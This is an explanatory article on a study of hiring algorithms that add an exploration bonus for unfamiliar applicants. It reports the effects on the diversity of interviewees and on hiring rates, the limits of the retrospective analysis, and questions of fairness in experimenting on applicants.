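The bonus is larger for applicants who differ from those in the training data, especially on features that vary little in that data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 past interviewees attended a community college. If this is the only feature, the bonus is 0.31 for a new applicant who attended one and 0.003 for anyone else. After the firm interviews another 90 community college applicants, the bonus for that group falls to about 0.10, and their scores depend more on how those already interviewed did.

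The researchers tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. The researchers trained models on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then applied them to applications from January 2018 to April 2019. They compared the exploration model with a standard model without the bonus, updating both after every 100 applicants. Both models predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed.

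| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Standard model with quotas by race | 18.6% | 10% |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploration model without race or sex | 14.1% | slightly below 27% |

The standard model learned from the outcomes of applicants who got interviews. Training on such outcomes can reverse a bias, but this model chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The reversal requires that the people choosing applicants know something useful that isn't in the data. These recruiters probably didn't, since they never met the applicants and saw little beyond the recorded facts. The company had also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters picked did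 no better than those lenient recruiters picked.

Removing race and sex from the exploration model lowered the Black and Hispanic share from 24.3% to 14.1% and raised the Asian share from 43% to 63%. When the model had data on race, it treated Asian applicants as familiar because most applicants were Asian. Without that data, their less common schools and jobs made them look more unusual. Here, too, the effect of hiding group membership would have been hard to predict.

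The study was retrospective, so the models did not choose real interviewees. For applicants the company never interviewed, Li and colleagues estimated the chance of being hired from the results of similar people who were interviewed. This would overstate the models' success if recruiters had screened out weak applicants for reasons missing from the data, though the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters suggests they had not. The models could also learn only from people whom both they and the recruiters had chosen, and neither showed clear signs of learning over the 16 months. In a simulation where Black applicants steadily became more likely to succeed, the exploration model detected the change much sooner than the standard one. In simulations where the quality of applicants from a minority group fell, the exploration model selected far fewer of them, which a fixed quota would not do.

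With the exploration model, an estimated 27% of interviews led to a hire, compared with 32% with the standard model. That is about 50 fewer hires per 1,000 interviews. The gap had closed by the end of the study, although the estimates were noisy. Both models did far better than the recruiters.

It also raises a question of fairness, because an applicant with a better predicted chance can lose an interview to someone the company wants to learn about. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) proposes a standard that forbids this, under which an algorithm may rank one person above another only when it is certain that the first is better. Ordinary rankings often break this rule too, because they put a predicted 31% ahead of a predicted 30% even when the difference could easily be chance. A lottery among applicants whom the model can't reliably tell apart would satisfy the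 rule and still produce new evidence, though more slowly than deliberately selecting unfamiliar applicants.

The possible harm to the person selected depends on the decision. An applicant who gets an unexpected interview loses a few hours at worst, while a borrower who gets an unexpected loan and can't repay it may end up in serious debt. Experimenting on people seems easier to defend when it gives them an opportunity at little risk.

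New interviews help only if their results are free of the old preference. Li and colleagues defined quality as whether the company hired the applicant, and acknowledged that managers' biases could affect this. Performance ratings and promotions were available for only a few hundred employees, and the ratings were also managers' opinions. If interviewers undervalue graduates of unknown colleges as much as the résumé screeners did, interviewing hundreds of these graduates will train the model to predict, with growing confidence, that they are not worth hiring.
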